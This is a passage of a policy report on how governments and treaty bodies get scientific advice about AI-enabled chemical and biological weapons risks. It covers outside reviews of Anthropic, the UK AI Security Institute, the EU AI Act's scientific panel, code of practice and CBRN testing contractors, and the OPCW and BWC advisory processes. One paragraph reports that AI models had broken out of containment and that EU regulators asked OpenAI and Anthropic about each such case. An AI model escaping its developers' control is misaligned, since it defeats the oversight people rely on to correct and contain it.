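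A parallel review shows that such outsiders can disagree in public. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the section on the risks of automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, with access to non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can see what METR objected to and what Anthropic proposed to change, which is more than NIST's open call for comments on chem-bio models provided.

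Reviewers who only read documents can miss failures in how safeguards are applied. Anthropic first released models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Someone who read the full safeguards report in May 2025 could have judged whether the filters were well designed, but would have learned of the gap only if the report mentioned it. To find it independently, a reviewer would have needed access to the running system.

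The company also decides whether a review takes place. Anthropic let outsiders assess a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1 for some risks, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological ones. *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed with the company, on the public evidence, that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to create a novel weapon. But it objected that this conclusion rested on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. A second opinion would be most useful here, because with so few specialists, one person's mistake could change the result.

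Reviewers may also depend financially on the companies they assess. SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading AI developers and has given them lists of dangerous topics to remove from training data. Mueller and Donoughe also report grants from an industry body. This work gives SecureBio knowledge that few others have, and it probably makes models safer. But a group that publishes a harsh review may lose future contracts. Paying reviewers from a public fund or a levy on developers would reduce that risk, as long as the company under review did not choose the reviewer.

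Individual scientists have even less bargaining power. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, told The New York Times that the chatbot had described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and had included steps he had not asked about. The company added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Speaking to the newspaper let him warn the public, but readers could not see the exchange or judge the new safeguards.

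### Access against independence

Staff scientists have clear advantages over the arrangements in the previous sections. They can test a model before its release, when the developer can still change it, and repeat the test on the next version. They can also see evidence that nobody would submit in response to an open call. A part-time committee would probably not do as well at deciding whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards this month.

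Much of the institutes' access to AI models depends on companies' goodwill. UK AISI, a research organisation, gets early access by collaborating closely with developers. In the United States, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that no comprehensive federal regime requires pre-release review or outside audits. A company that dislikes an institute's findings could share less next time. The institutes therefore have some reason to keep their criticism private, although a private warning may also get a faster response than a public one.

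The British government's plans have increased this dependence. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million more, mostly as free use of their models. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will be an independent non-profit that works on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments. It will not test its donors' products, so the conflict of interest is indirect. But the government's biosecurity work would suffer if its relations with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which UK AISI tests, got worse.

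People also move between the institute and AI companies. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Matt Clifford moved in the other direction. He was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser, the post Leung now holds, and *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes him, as Anthropic's head of international affairs, praising the new lab. An institute that refused to hire from AI companies would struggle to find people who can get the best performance out of a model. The greater worry is that staff who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. There is no public evidence that this has softened a finding, and the institute reports breaking through every system's safeguards. A waiting period before staff join a company whose models they have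 tested would help, but it would make the institute's jobs less attractive.

Ministers are another source of pressure. Staff scientists report to the government throughout their work, whereas a National Academies sponsor sees no findings until the outside review is over. Ministers also set the institutes' budgets and can change their priorities, as the American institute's two name changes since 2023 illustrate. If a result is suppressed, vetted staff cannot easily make it public.

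Outsiders can't check much of the work, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If UK AISI's unpublished laboratory studies contain a mistake, only the people who made it or rely on it may be able to notice. Governments could submit to outside review, as Anthropic did with METR. Each year, a few cleared virologists and chemists from outside the institute could read its restricted studies and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This would cost little beside a budget of £66 million, and it need not delay urgent warnings, because the reviewers could read the studies afterwards.

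## The European Union's paid scientific panel and its code of practice

The British and American institutes can test new models mainly because companies let them, whereas the European Union has legal powers over the same companies. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines. The Commission's AI Office does this work, with scientific help from a standing panel of 60 experts and from contractors who build tests. Another group of independent experts drafted a code of practice for developers.

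The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse among the dangers that their developers must manage. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duties mostly do not cover specialised biological models, because the Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and a model that generates DNA sequences does neither. NIST's misuse guidelines have a similar gap.

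### How the Commission chose the panel

Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The European Commission can appoint up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, as long as it has qualified applicants and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

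The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have expertise in at least one of eight areas. Cyberattack has its own area, but CBRN is grouped with manipulation, loss of control, discrimination and several other risks, so the Commission could have filled that area without choosing a chemist or biologist. Applicants also needed a record of scientific impact in AI research or in the study of AI's effects, so an experienced virologist who had never written about AI would have struggled to qualify.

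Hundreds of people applied to join the panel, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, worried about the national quotas, which member states had pressed the Commission to include. He doubted that every small country had someone ready to assess the most advanced models, and thought earlier European expert groups had relied too much on generalists. He wanted people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that make them.

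The European Commission lists among the panel's 60 members Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, as their chair. Forty-nine members count towards the four-fifths nationality quota, one more than the minimum.

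The list gives members' nationalities instead of their fields, but at least two specialise in biosecurity. Cassidy Nelson has led biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Jassi Pannu works at the Johns Hopkins centre that answered NIST's open calls. Both are physicians, not chemists. Nelson is Australian and Pannu is Canadian, so both hold places from the small share open to people from outside the region. A stricter quota might have left the panel with even less knowledge of biology.

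Panel members may not work for a provider of AI models or systems, or have a contract with one, during their term. This is stricter than the American rules, but former employees can still serve. Miles Brundage, for example, was a senior adviser at OpenAI until 2024. Members declare their current investments and their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years. The Commission publishes these declarations, whereas US advisers normally file theirs confidentially.

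Panel members are also harder to dismiss than most US advisers. The regulation allows members to be removed from the panel if they resign or break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for applications also allows removal of members who can no longer contribute effectively, a vaguer ground that a hostile official could interpret broadly.

### Who gets paid

Only some of the panel's members are paid. For each task that the AI Office requests, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, and all three receive a fee. The other members are expected to prepare for and attend meetings and comment on documents, but they receive only travel expenses and, sometimes, subsistence. The regulation and the call don't give a rate for the fee and instead refer to the Commission's general rules on paying outside experts.

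Paying for reports rather than membership makes some sense, since the money goes to the people doing the most work. But applicants could not know how often they would be chosen or how much they would earn. A postdoctoral researcher who needed the income could not have counted on it, so the panel is a weak test of whether pay attracts people who would otherwise not apply.

The regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Members can start work on their own initiative, including on a warning about a dangerous model, but that work is unpaid. This protects them from suspicion of raising alarms for money, though it also means that a warning about biological misuse may depend on whether Nelson, Pannu or a colleague has a few free weeks.

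### How the panel can raise an alarm

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. It can also include information that members have gathered themselves, according to the text of Article 90 on ai-act-law.eu.

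The regulation requires a different level of support for each of the panel's main powers. The numbers below are for a panel with all 60 seats filled.

| What members want | Support they need | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing with outside groups | 3 members | The chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise it |
| A developer's documents | 20 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
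| A qualified alert | 31 members | The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to act or close the alert |

The two-week limit is short compared with those in the other arrangements, although it stops running if the AI Office asks for more information. The Office doesn't have to agree with an alert. If it acts, it can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes, and three panel members then advise on the measures.

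Confidential evidence is hard to use in this procedure. When the Commission obtains a developer's documents at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and contributors for that task may read them. An alert needs a majority of the whole panel. If three members found something alarming in a company's unpublished biology tests, at least 28 others would have to vote for an alert without having seen the tests. Most of them would be relying on the judgement of two or three colleagues anyway, because the field has so few specialists, but a hesitant member could reasonably abstain on the grounds of not having seen the evidence.

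Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission announced the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

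No alert had become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's account of that month's meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention one. Members discussed the scope of their first work on CBRN risks there, so they had probably not yet examined any particular model for those risks in depth.

### Drafting the code of practice

The code of practice came before the panel and involved far more people. The Act required the Commission to have a code ready by May 2025, so that developers would know how to meet duties starting that August. In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risks, reducing them technically and managing them inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed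 up to take part.

The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in online meetings, and the chairs rewrote it. Commenters could check each new version for their corrections, as they could with NIST's misuse guidelines. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says it supported the AI Office in preparing the code.

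Few of the chairs and vice-chairs worked in biology. Matthias Samwald, who chaired the group on assessing risks, works on AI in biomedicine at the Medical University of Vienna. The others came mainly from computer science, law and AI policy, and none was a laboratory virologist or a chemist. Experts on biological weapons could comment as participants, but the chairs also had hundreds of other comments to consider, many of them about copyright.

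The place of CBRN risk in the code was secure from the start. The first draft named six kinds of systemic risk, including CBRN, cyberattack and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, every developer had to assess only four: CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks for developers to consider, and civil society groups objected strongly. The Act's introductory text already referred to AI lowering the barriers to developing CBRN weapons, so it is hard to credit the drafting process with putting CBRN risk in the code.

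The first draft concentrated on attacks. The final text also covers accidents, which NIST had excluded from its second draft, and it covers models that make an attack worse as well as those that make one easier.

### What the code asks of developers

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, two months late and just over three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law, and those that don't sign have to show it by other means. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

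The safety chapter requires a signatory to work out how its model could contribute to a CBRN attack or accident. The signatory must then test the model with current methods and make a serious effort to bring out its full capabilities. Before release, it must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report its reasoning to the AI Office. These requirements are worded more firmly than NIST's draft.

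The code also calls for signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test the model. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the full process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. This exception could matter a great deal for biology and chemistry, where qualified evaluators are scarce.

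Anthropic signed the code but disclosed no outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks. This is not necessarily a breach, because the company may have relied on an exception or shown the AI Office an unpublished assessment.

The code leaves most scientific decisions to the companies. It doesn't list pathogens, set test scores or define how much uplift is too much. Signatories set and justify their own levels of acceptable risk. The chairs had good reasons for this, since a fixed score would soon be out of date and a precise list of dangerous capabilities could be an information hazard. The AI Office therefore needs specialists who can recognize when a company's justification is self-serving rather than sound.

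### Complaints about the process

Companies and their critics both complained about how the Commission ran the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, objected in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to crowded online meetings and written comments. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start, saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers.

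The case for talking to developers separately was stronger for CBRN, because they have run the tests and won't describe the results in a call with hundreds of strangers. The better remedy would have been to hold similar closed sessions for independent virologists and chemists, who also know things they shouldn't say in front of a large audience.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission replied to such objections that the code was voluntary, but warned that companies that did not sign might face closer scrutiny. The public dispute was mostly about law and cost, and little of it concerned whether the biology in the code was right.

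At least four of the 13 people who led the drafting now sit on the scientific panel: Bengio, Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know why each sentence is there, which will help when a company disputes its meaning. They may also be slower than newcomers to conclude that the code has a weakness.

### Buying tests from contractors

The Commission has also paid for specialised knowledge that the panel is short of. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a tender worth €9,080,000, divided into six lots. Five lots each covered one kind of risk, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. The contractors for the five risk lots would run workshops on how harm might occur, build tests, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and then monitor it.

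The CBRN lot had a budget of about €1.8 million, roughly what Britain's institute would spend on a dozen mid-grade virologists for a year. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won it. The consortium promised the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop the biological tests under its second large government contract of this kind, after one from the American institute. The other members include SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

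Hiring SecureBio saves the AI Office from building biological tests from scratch, but Europe and the United States now depend partly on the same small group for such tests. If SecureBio overlooks a risk, both governments may overlook it too. None of the three partners named here is mainly a chemistry organisation, so chemistry could again get less attention than biology.

The panel's strict rule on independence does not extend to the AI Office's contractors. Panel members cannot have a contract with an AI company during their term, but SecureBio, one of the contractors, licenses its tests to several leading developers. The panel and the contractors also overlap. Adam Gleave, who sits on the panel, co-founded FAR.AI, and Anderljung has long worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The panel advises the Office on testing methods, which could include FAR.AI's. The Commission has to consider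 conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so it can keep both men from reviewing their colleagues' work, but with so few specialists available, it may then struggle to find another reviewer.

### Since enforcement began

The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a software company, told the site that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. The AI Office also opened an anonymous reporting channel for people with inside knowledge of a company, such as an engineer or contractor who knows that it skipped a biology test.

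On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. A false or misleading answer can bring a fine, so the Office can ask a signatory who tested its model for biological misuse and expect a true answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can appoint a panel member to do so.

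Accounts differ on how many companies had to explain their safety measures. Mondaq reports that the requests sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data, but Arab 48 says the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers about safety and security. At an industry summit in October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that all the major AI companies had received questions about safety and complained that companies spent too little time on testing, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. OpenAI's finance chief, speaking at the same event, asked for a balance between safety and speed.

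The panel's clearest contribution so far concerns AI systems escaping their developers' control, rather than chemical or biological risks. It held a special meeting on such escapes on 9 October. By late November, the AI Office had included the panel's questions in requests asking OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken out of containment. Few of the other arrangements have such a direct, visible link between a scientist's question and an official document. But this was a fairly easy case, because the incidents were already public and several panel members had spent years studying the problem.

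Some campaigners doubt that questions are enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other organisations pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including test results. Virkkunen has defended the Act, saying it can keep up with the technology and citing the panel's recommendations and the guidance companies receive on how to test their models and how long to allow. For biology, the consortium's testers and the two or three panel members who could interpret their findings would do much of the checking.

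## Scientific advice under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Governments in Washington, London and Brussels seem to have found it easier to recruit biologists than chemists for advice on AI. Chemists are central to an older international body, the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and a working group of its board published a report on AI in March 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no such board. Its member states have been negotiating over one for almost four years, and their last scheduled session is in December 2026.

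### A board with a place in the treaty

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board. The Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) appoints its members for their expertise in sciences relevant to the treaty, after consulting member states. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the board has 25 members who serve rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. They sit as individuals, so they can disagree with their own governments.

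The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups of board members and outside specialists to study one subject. A board made up largely of chemists can therefore bring in AI researchers for a year without giving them permanent seats.

The board had followed AI for more than a decade before it had an AI working group. According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the board noted in 2012 that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing and spreading. In 2018 it recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI, and in 2022 it held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry. Its 2023 report asked for close monitoring of AI-assisted chemistry. The Director-General called the spread of AI particularly striking in a written reply, and in April 2024 brought ten outside experts to The Hague to discuss it. The decision to create the working group followed in July.

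The link from advice to action is clearer here than for most of the American boards, although the action was largely a request for more advice. In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty, with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to OPCW (2025), the conference highlighted the need to make AI's benefits accessible to all regions and to use AI to help developing countries carry out the treaty.

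### A year's work by fifteen people

The working group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The OPCW asked it to examine the risks and opportunities of AI in six technical areas, from planning the synthesis of a chemical to training inspectors. It also had to consider what signs might reveal misuse and which existing safeguards could help prevent it.

The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. Board member Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it. Slides prepared after the report's release (OPCW, 2026) list members from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria alongside the four subgroups that did the detailed work.

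The full group met in person three times. The April and September meetings were at the OPCW's premises in the Netherlands. OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) places the June meeting in Shanghai, at an AI centre linked to BRICS, a grouping of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Members also met regularly online, and some gathered in December to draft the report. The group heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from members and three from OPCW staff. The European Union and the United States paid for the work and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so neither the United States nor China could easily dismiss the result as the other's project.

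All 15 members had to agree on the findings and recommendations. The report is about 120 pages long, and the group used AI tools in its work.

### Planning and making a toxic chemical

Chemists often plan a synthesis backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They start with the molecule they want, work out which simpler molecules could combine to form it, and repeat this until they reach chemicals they can buy. AI tools trained on large collections of past reactions can now propose whole synthesis routes, along with reagents and reaction conditions.

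The OPCW's working group concluded that such tools make it easier and quicker to plan the synthesis of a highly toxic chemical. An attacker would still need the starting materials, suitable equipment, and the practical experience to fix a reaction that fails or to make it work on a larger scale. The group drew mainly on its speakers and on published research, which are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how much a novice would gain from them. Its work does not provide a figure for uplift in chemistry, so guidance writers who want one will need another source.

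Some suppliers of synthesis-planning tools check little or nothing about their users. Some of the tools are open-source programs that run on the user's own computer, so guidance that relies on monitoring users would cover only part of the market, as is the case with released model weights.

Automation could weaken the other obstacles. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the experiment. The working group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. These systems are still most common in advanced research, but the group expects them to spread. Someone who rents robots does not have to buy glassware or hire a chemist, and the group warns that these systems could change the signs by which governments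 recognise a weapons programme.

The provider of a cloud laboratory has to buy the chemicals and run the reactions, and it may keep a digital record of every step. If it also checks its customers, an attacker could be easier to catch there than in a private workshop. The working group accepts that automated laboratories may improve transparency, depending on how their operators design and govern them. It wants the OPCW to monitor the field, talk to leading developers and run exercises based on realistic uses.

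### Sixteen recommendations

Eight of the group's 16 recommendations concern how the OPCW's own staff could use AI. Staff could, for instance, use software to read the declarations that countries submit about their chemical activities, with a person checking the results, or train inspectors in simulated factories. The group also advised the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, because its expertise is in chemistry and many relevant advances happen in other fields.

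Several of the group's other recommendations directly concern misuse. It advised the OPCW to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to those that give access without checks, and to warn the companies about the risks. It also proposed partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals.

The OPCW should also draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, possibly through workshops with experts from member states. The group suggested a few initial signs, including unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis platform, anonymous automated access for sensitive questions, and rapid work on new precursors. A medicinal chemist who makes dozens of new compounds in a month could trigger the last sign for innocent reasons. The workshops would need people from drug companies who can describe normal work, or authorities will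 spend their time on false alarms.

The most delicate recommendation is that staff explore AI tools to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents. The tools might find new routes to those agents, particularly ones that avoid controlled chemicals, and predict properties such as toxicity and how easily a detector would pick them up. Inspectors need to know about any route that gets around the lists, since chemical controls depend so much on watching purchases, but an attacker would want the same information. The Johns Hopkins centre raised with NIST the danger that other countries could mistake such work for weapons research, which is less likely if an international inspectorate does it instead of a single government. But the inspectorate would probably have to keep the results from most of its member states, which would be awkward because it answers to all of them.

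Some of these steps, such as compiling a list of software companies, are mostly up to the Director-General. Others depend on member states, which control the OPCW's budget. One proposal, to pair countries that are advanced in AI with countries that are not, requires some of the advanced ones to volunteer. States have so far supported the work with money and meeting places, which commits them to much less than the recommendations would.

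### The treaty without a board

The Chemical Weapons Convention created an organisation, the OPCW, whose Director-General can appoint a board of scientific advisers. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit at the United Nations, so its member states have to agree on who would choose the advisers and whom they would report to.

A Russian paper for the BWC Eighth Review Conference (2016) suggested a Scientific Advisory Committee that would work from 2017 to 2021, but states did not create it. In 2022 the next review conference decided to develop a mechanism for scientific advice (quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The conference gave the Working Group, which is open to all member states, the job of recommending how the mechanism should operate.

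CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, follows the negotiations. Earlier CBW Events reports described two models that had dominated past proposals for scientific advice. A small selected panel, like the OPCW's, can quickly study a new issue in depth. A body open to experts from every country involves more of the members, which matters when all of them have to accept the result. CBW Events reported that in December 2024 the Working Group's chair proposed having both, with a Review Group for all states and a Reporting Committee of 25 experts. Delegates generally considered this plan more mature than a parallel one for international cooperation.

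| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft plan for the Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | One board of 25 experts | A Review Group open to all states and a small Reporting Committee of experts |
| Who chooses the experts | The Director-General, after consulting states | States nominate them, and part of the selection text is in dispute |
| Whom the experts represent | Themselves | Themselves |
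| Temporary working groups | Yes | Yes, for a specific time |
| Who receives the advice | The Director-General, who can respond to it | All states every year, and the review conference every five years |

### What the states disagree about

Delegations have disagreed over how to choose the experts. The treaty's members form three groups that date from the Cold War (Western, Eastern and Non-Aligned), and Russia has declared itself a group of one. According to CBW Events, many delegations saw in August 2025 that these groups would work poorly for choosing a committee, and the most common suggestion was to use the UN's five regional groups instead. A year later, the United States was the only delegation not to accept compromise wording on geography and gender in the selection of experts.

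Delegations also disagree about the role of consensus. Scientists may say they have a consensus when most of them broadly agree, but in diplomacy a consensus rule lets a single government block a decision. If that rule applied to the experts' findings, one member could keep an unwelcome sentence about AI out of a report. Speakers at UNIDIR's August 2026 meeting on the design of the mechanism thought that recording dissenting views openly was legitimate and often more useful. This seems the better approach for AI, where specialists still disagree about how much the tools help a novice. The chair set the question of consensus aside during the August session so that other work could continue.

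Another open question is what to do about an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Some delegates worried that declarations would have little effect without a penalty, and asked whether the country that nominated the expert should share the blame. Guthrie, who has made such declarations himself, thinks the risk to an expert's reputation is enough to make experts take declarations seriously. That may be true for a professor who depends on outside funding, but less so for a government scientist whose employer already knew about the conflict.

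Other obstacles have little to do with science. The draft creates the advisory body together with a mechanism for international cooperation, and delegates have been adjusting the two texts to match. The cooperation mechanism brings decades-old disputes over sanctions and export licences into the negotiations. In August the United States also objected to letting donors other than member states, such as the European Union, contribute to the cooperation fund. Because the Working Group adopts its report by consensus, a dispute over who may fund laboratory training could block the scientific advisory body.

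### Five working days left

CBW Events found that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, and named Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. At the start of the August 2026 session, several delegations declined to confirm wording they had already accepted informally. Delegations then settled how often the Review Group would report, how temporary working groups would operate and how to fill empty seats on the Reporting Committee. By the end of the session, states had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft.

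The negotiations may be further from success than that figure suggests. The remaining text includes the hardest questions, and all the agreement so far is provisional, so states can abandon any paragraph if they do not adopt the complete report. The Working Group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before a review conference in 2027. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wants that conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, because the following one is not due until 2032. The new body would not be permanent. According to a United Nations transcript of the August session, the draft has the review conference examine the body's work and decide whether to renew its mandate.

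Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that the whole process could collapse without a deal. Guthrie has heard individual delegates talk about moving the work to another forum. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no cooperation clause for states to dispute.

Meanwhile, diplomats get scientific advice at side events. The programme that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the August session includes a 45-minute briefing on AI and biological risk by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, together with the director of the Johns Hopkins centre. The speakers know what the newest models can do, but three of the four work for organisations that build them, and nobody was responsible for checking their claims and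 reporting back to all member states.

### The trial in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, which links about 150 science academies in more than 100 countries, organised a trial with the US National Academies to test how a hybrid mechanism might work, using AI as the subject. It first planned a single meeting, then added an online stage to test both halves of the model. On 14 November 2023, experts acting as the open body met online in two sessions with the same agenda, so that people in different time zones could attend. A smaller group acting as the expert committee met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024.

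The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) explains how the organisers chose participants. They took names from national academies, member states and their own contacts, and put scientific credentials ahead of nationality. They then balanced the list across the UN's five regional groups, and by gender and career stage. In Trieste, the participants wore personal name tags as a reminder that they spoke for themselves, not their countries.

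Thirty-eight people from 32 countries took part in the meeting, with 20 observers online, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). Peter McGrath of the partnership chaired it. The four vice-chairs came from institutions in Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, and one of the two rapporteurs was from the Pasteur Institute of Iran. Everyone was allowed to repeat afterwards what they had heard, but not to say who had said it.

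The meeting opened with three talks, which covered AI and the treaty, uses of AI such as tracking pests and disease in South Africa, and the abilities and limits of current tools. After a general discussion, the participants split into two groups. Both considered how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and then security. Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, acting as science adviser, drafted a report overnight, which the participants revised and accepted as an accurate record.

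### What the participants concluded about AI

The participants singled out protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty, because someone could use the same tools to design toxins or infectious proteins. They suggested that a temporary working group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists study it. Like the National Academies committee a year later, they pointed out that someone still has to turn a digital design into a physical product. They added that robots do not remove all need for skill, since somebody has to program and repair them. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

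They also thought that protein design tools could not yet design anything as complex as a virus. The following year, King and colleagues reported working bacteriophage genomes designed by AI, though they used whole-genome models instead of protein design tools. A standing body could have told member states about the result and explained that difference. Ambassador Meyer instead mentioned AI-designed viruses as a reason to hurry when he opened the August 2026 session.

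Some of the report's conclusions conflict. One passage describes AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by helping them share and analyse information. Another says AI could widen the gap, because using the tools well takes money and expertise. According to the report, the more hopeful discussion had left out those requirements. Including both points is useful, but the report does not indicate which effect is likely to be larger.

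The participants put more emphasis on the risk of false information than most AI guidance does. They worried that people could use AI to produce fake research papers that mislead governments about a biological threat, or undermine trust that other countries are keeping to the treaty. They also cautioned that excitement about AI could distract governments from older kinds of biological threat, which may still be easier to carry out.

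### What the trial showed about agreement and time

The organisers, judging their own exercise, concluded that the hybrid model works and that both stages added something. Their evidence for the second conclusion is mixed, because the November meeting was supposed to narrow the subject for Trieste, but the Trieste groups raised many of the same issues again.

The trial showed that scientists from 32 countries could agree on a common text in two days, including a rapporteur from an institute in Iran, whose government has been one of the main objectors in the formal negotiations. But the participants did not try to write recommendations, and it is much easier for 38 people to accept a list of possible benefits and dangers than to agree that countries should restrict a particular dataset. They also attended by invitation, so no government had picked a scientist to defend its position.

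The overnight draft is a misleading guide to how long such advice takes. The organisers estimated that an established board would need about a month for the same job. They had also spent time beforehand finding AI specialists beyond the usual biologists, planning the agenda and arranging visas. A real mechanism would need staff for this preparation, and the treaty's support unit is small.

The partnership presented its findings to delegates in Geneva in December 2024, during the session that discussed the chair's proposal. Only 26 people attended in person and just over 50 online, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. The proposal had the same two-part structure as the trial, but states were already considering that structure before the trial began, so the resemblance does not show that the trial changed anyone's mind.

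### What national guidance writers can use

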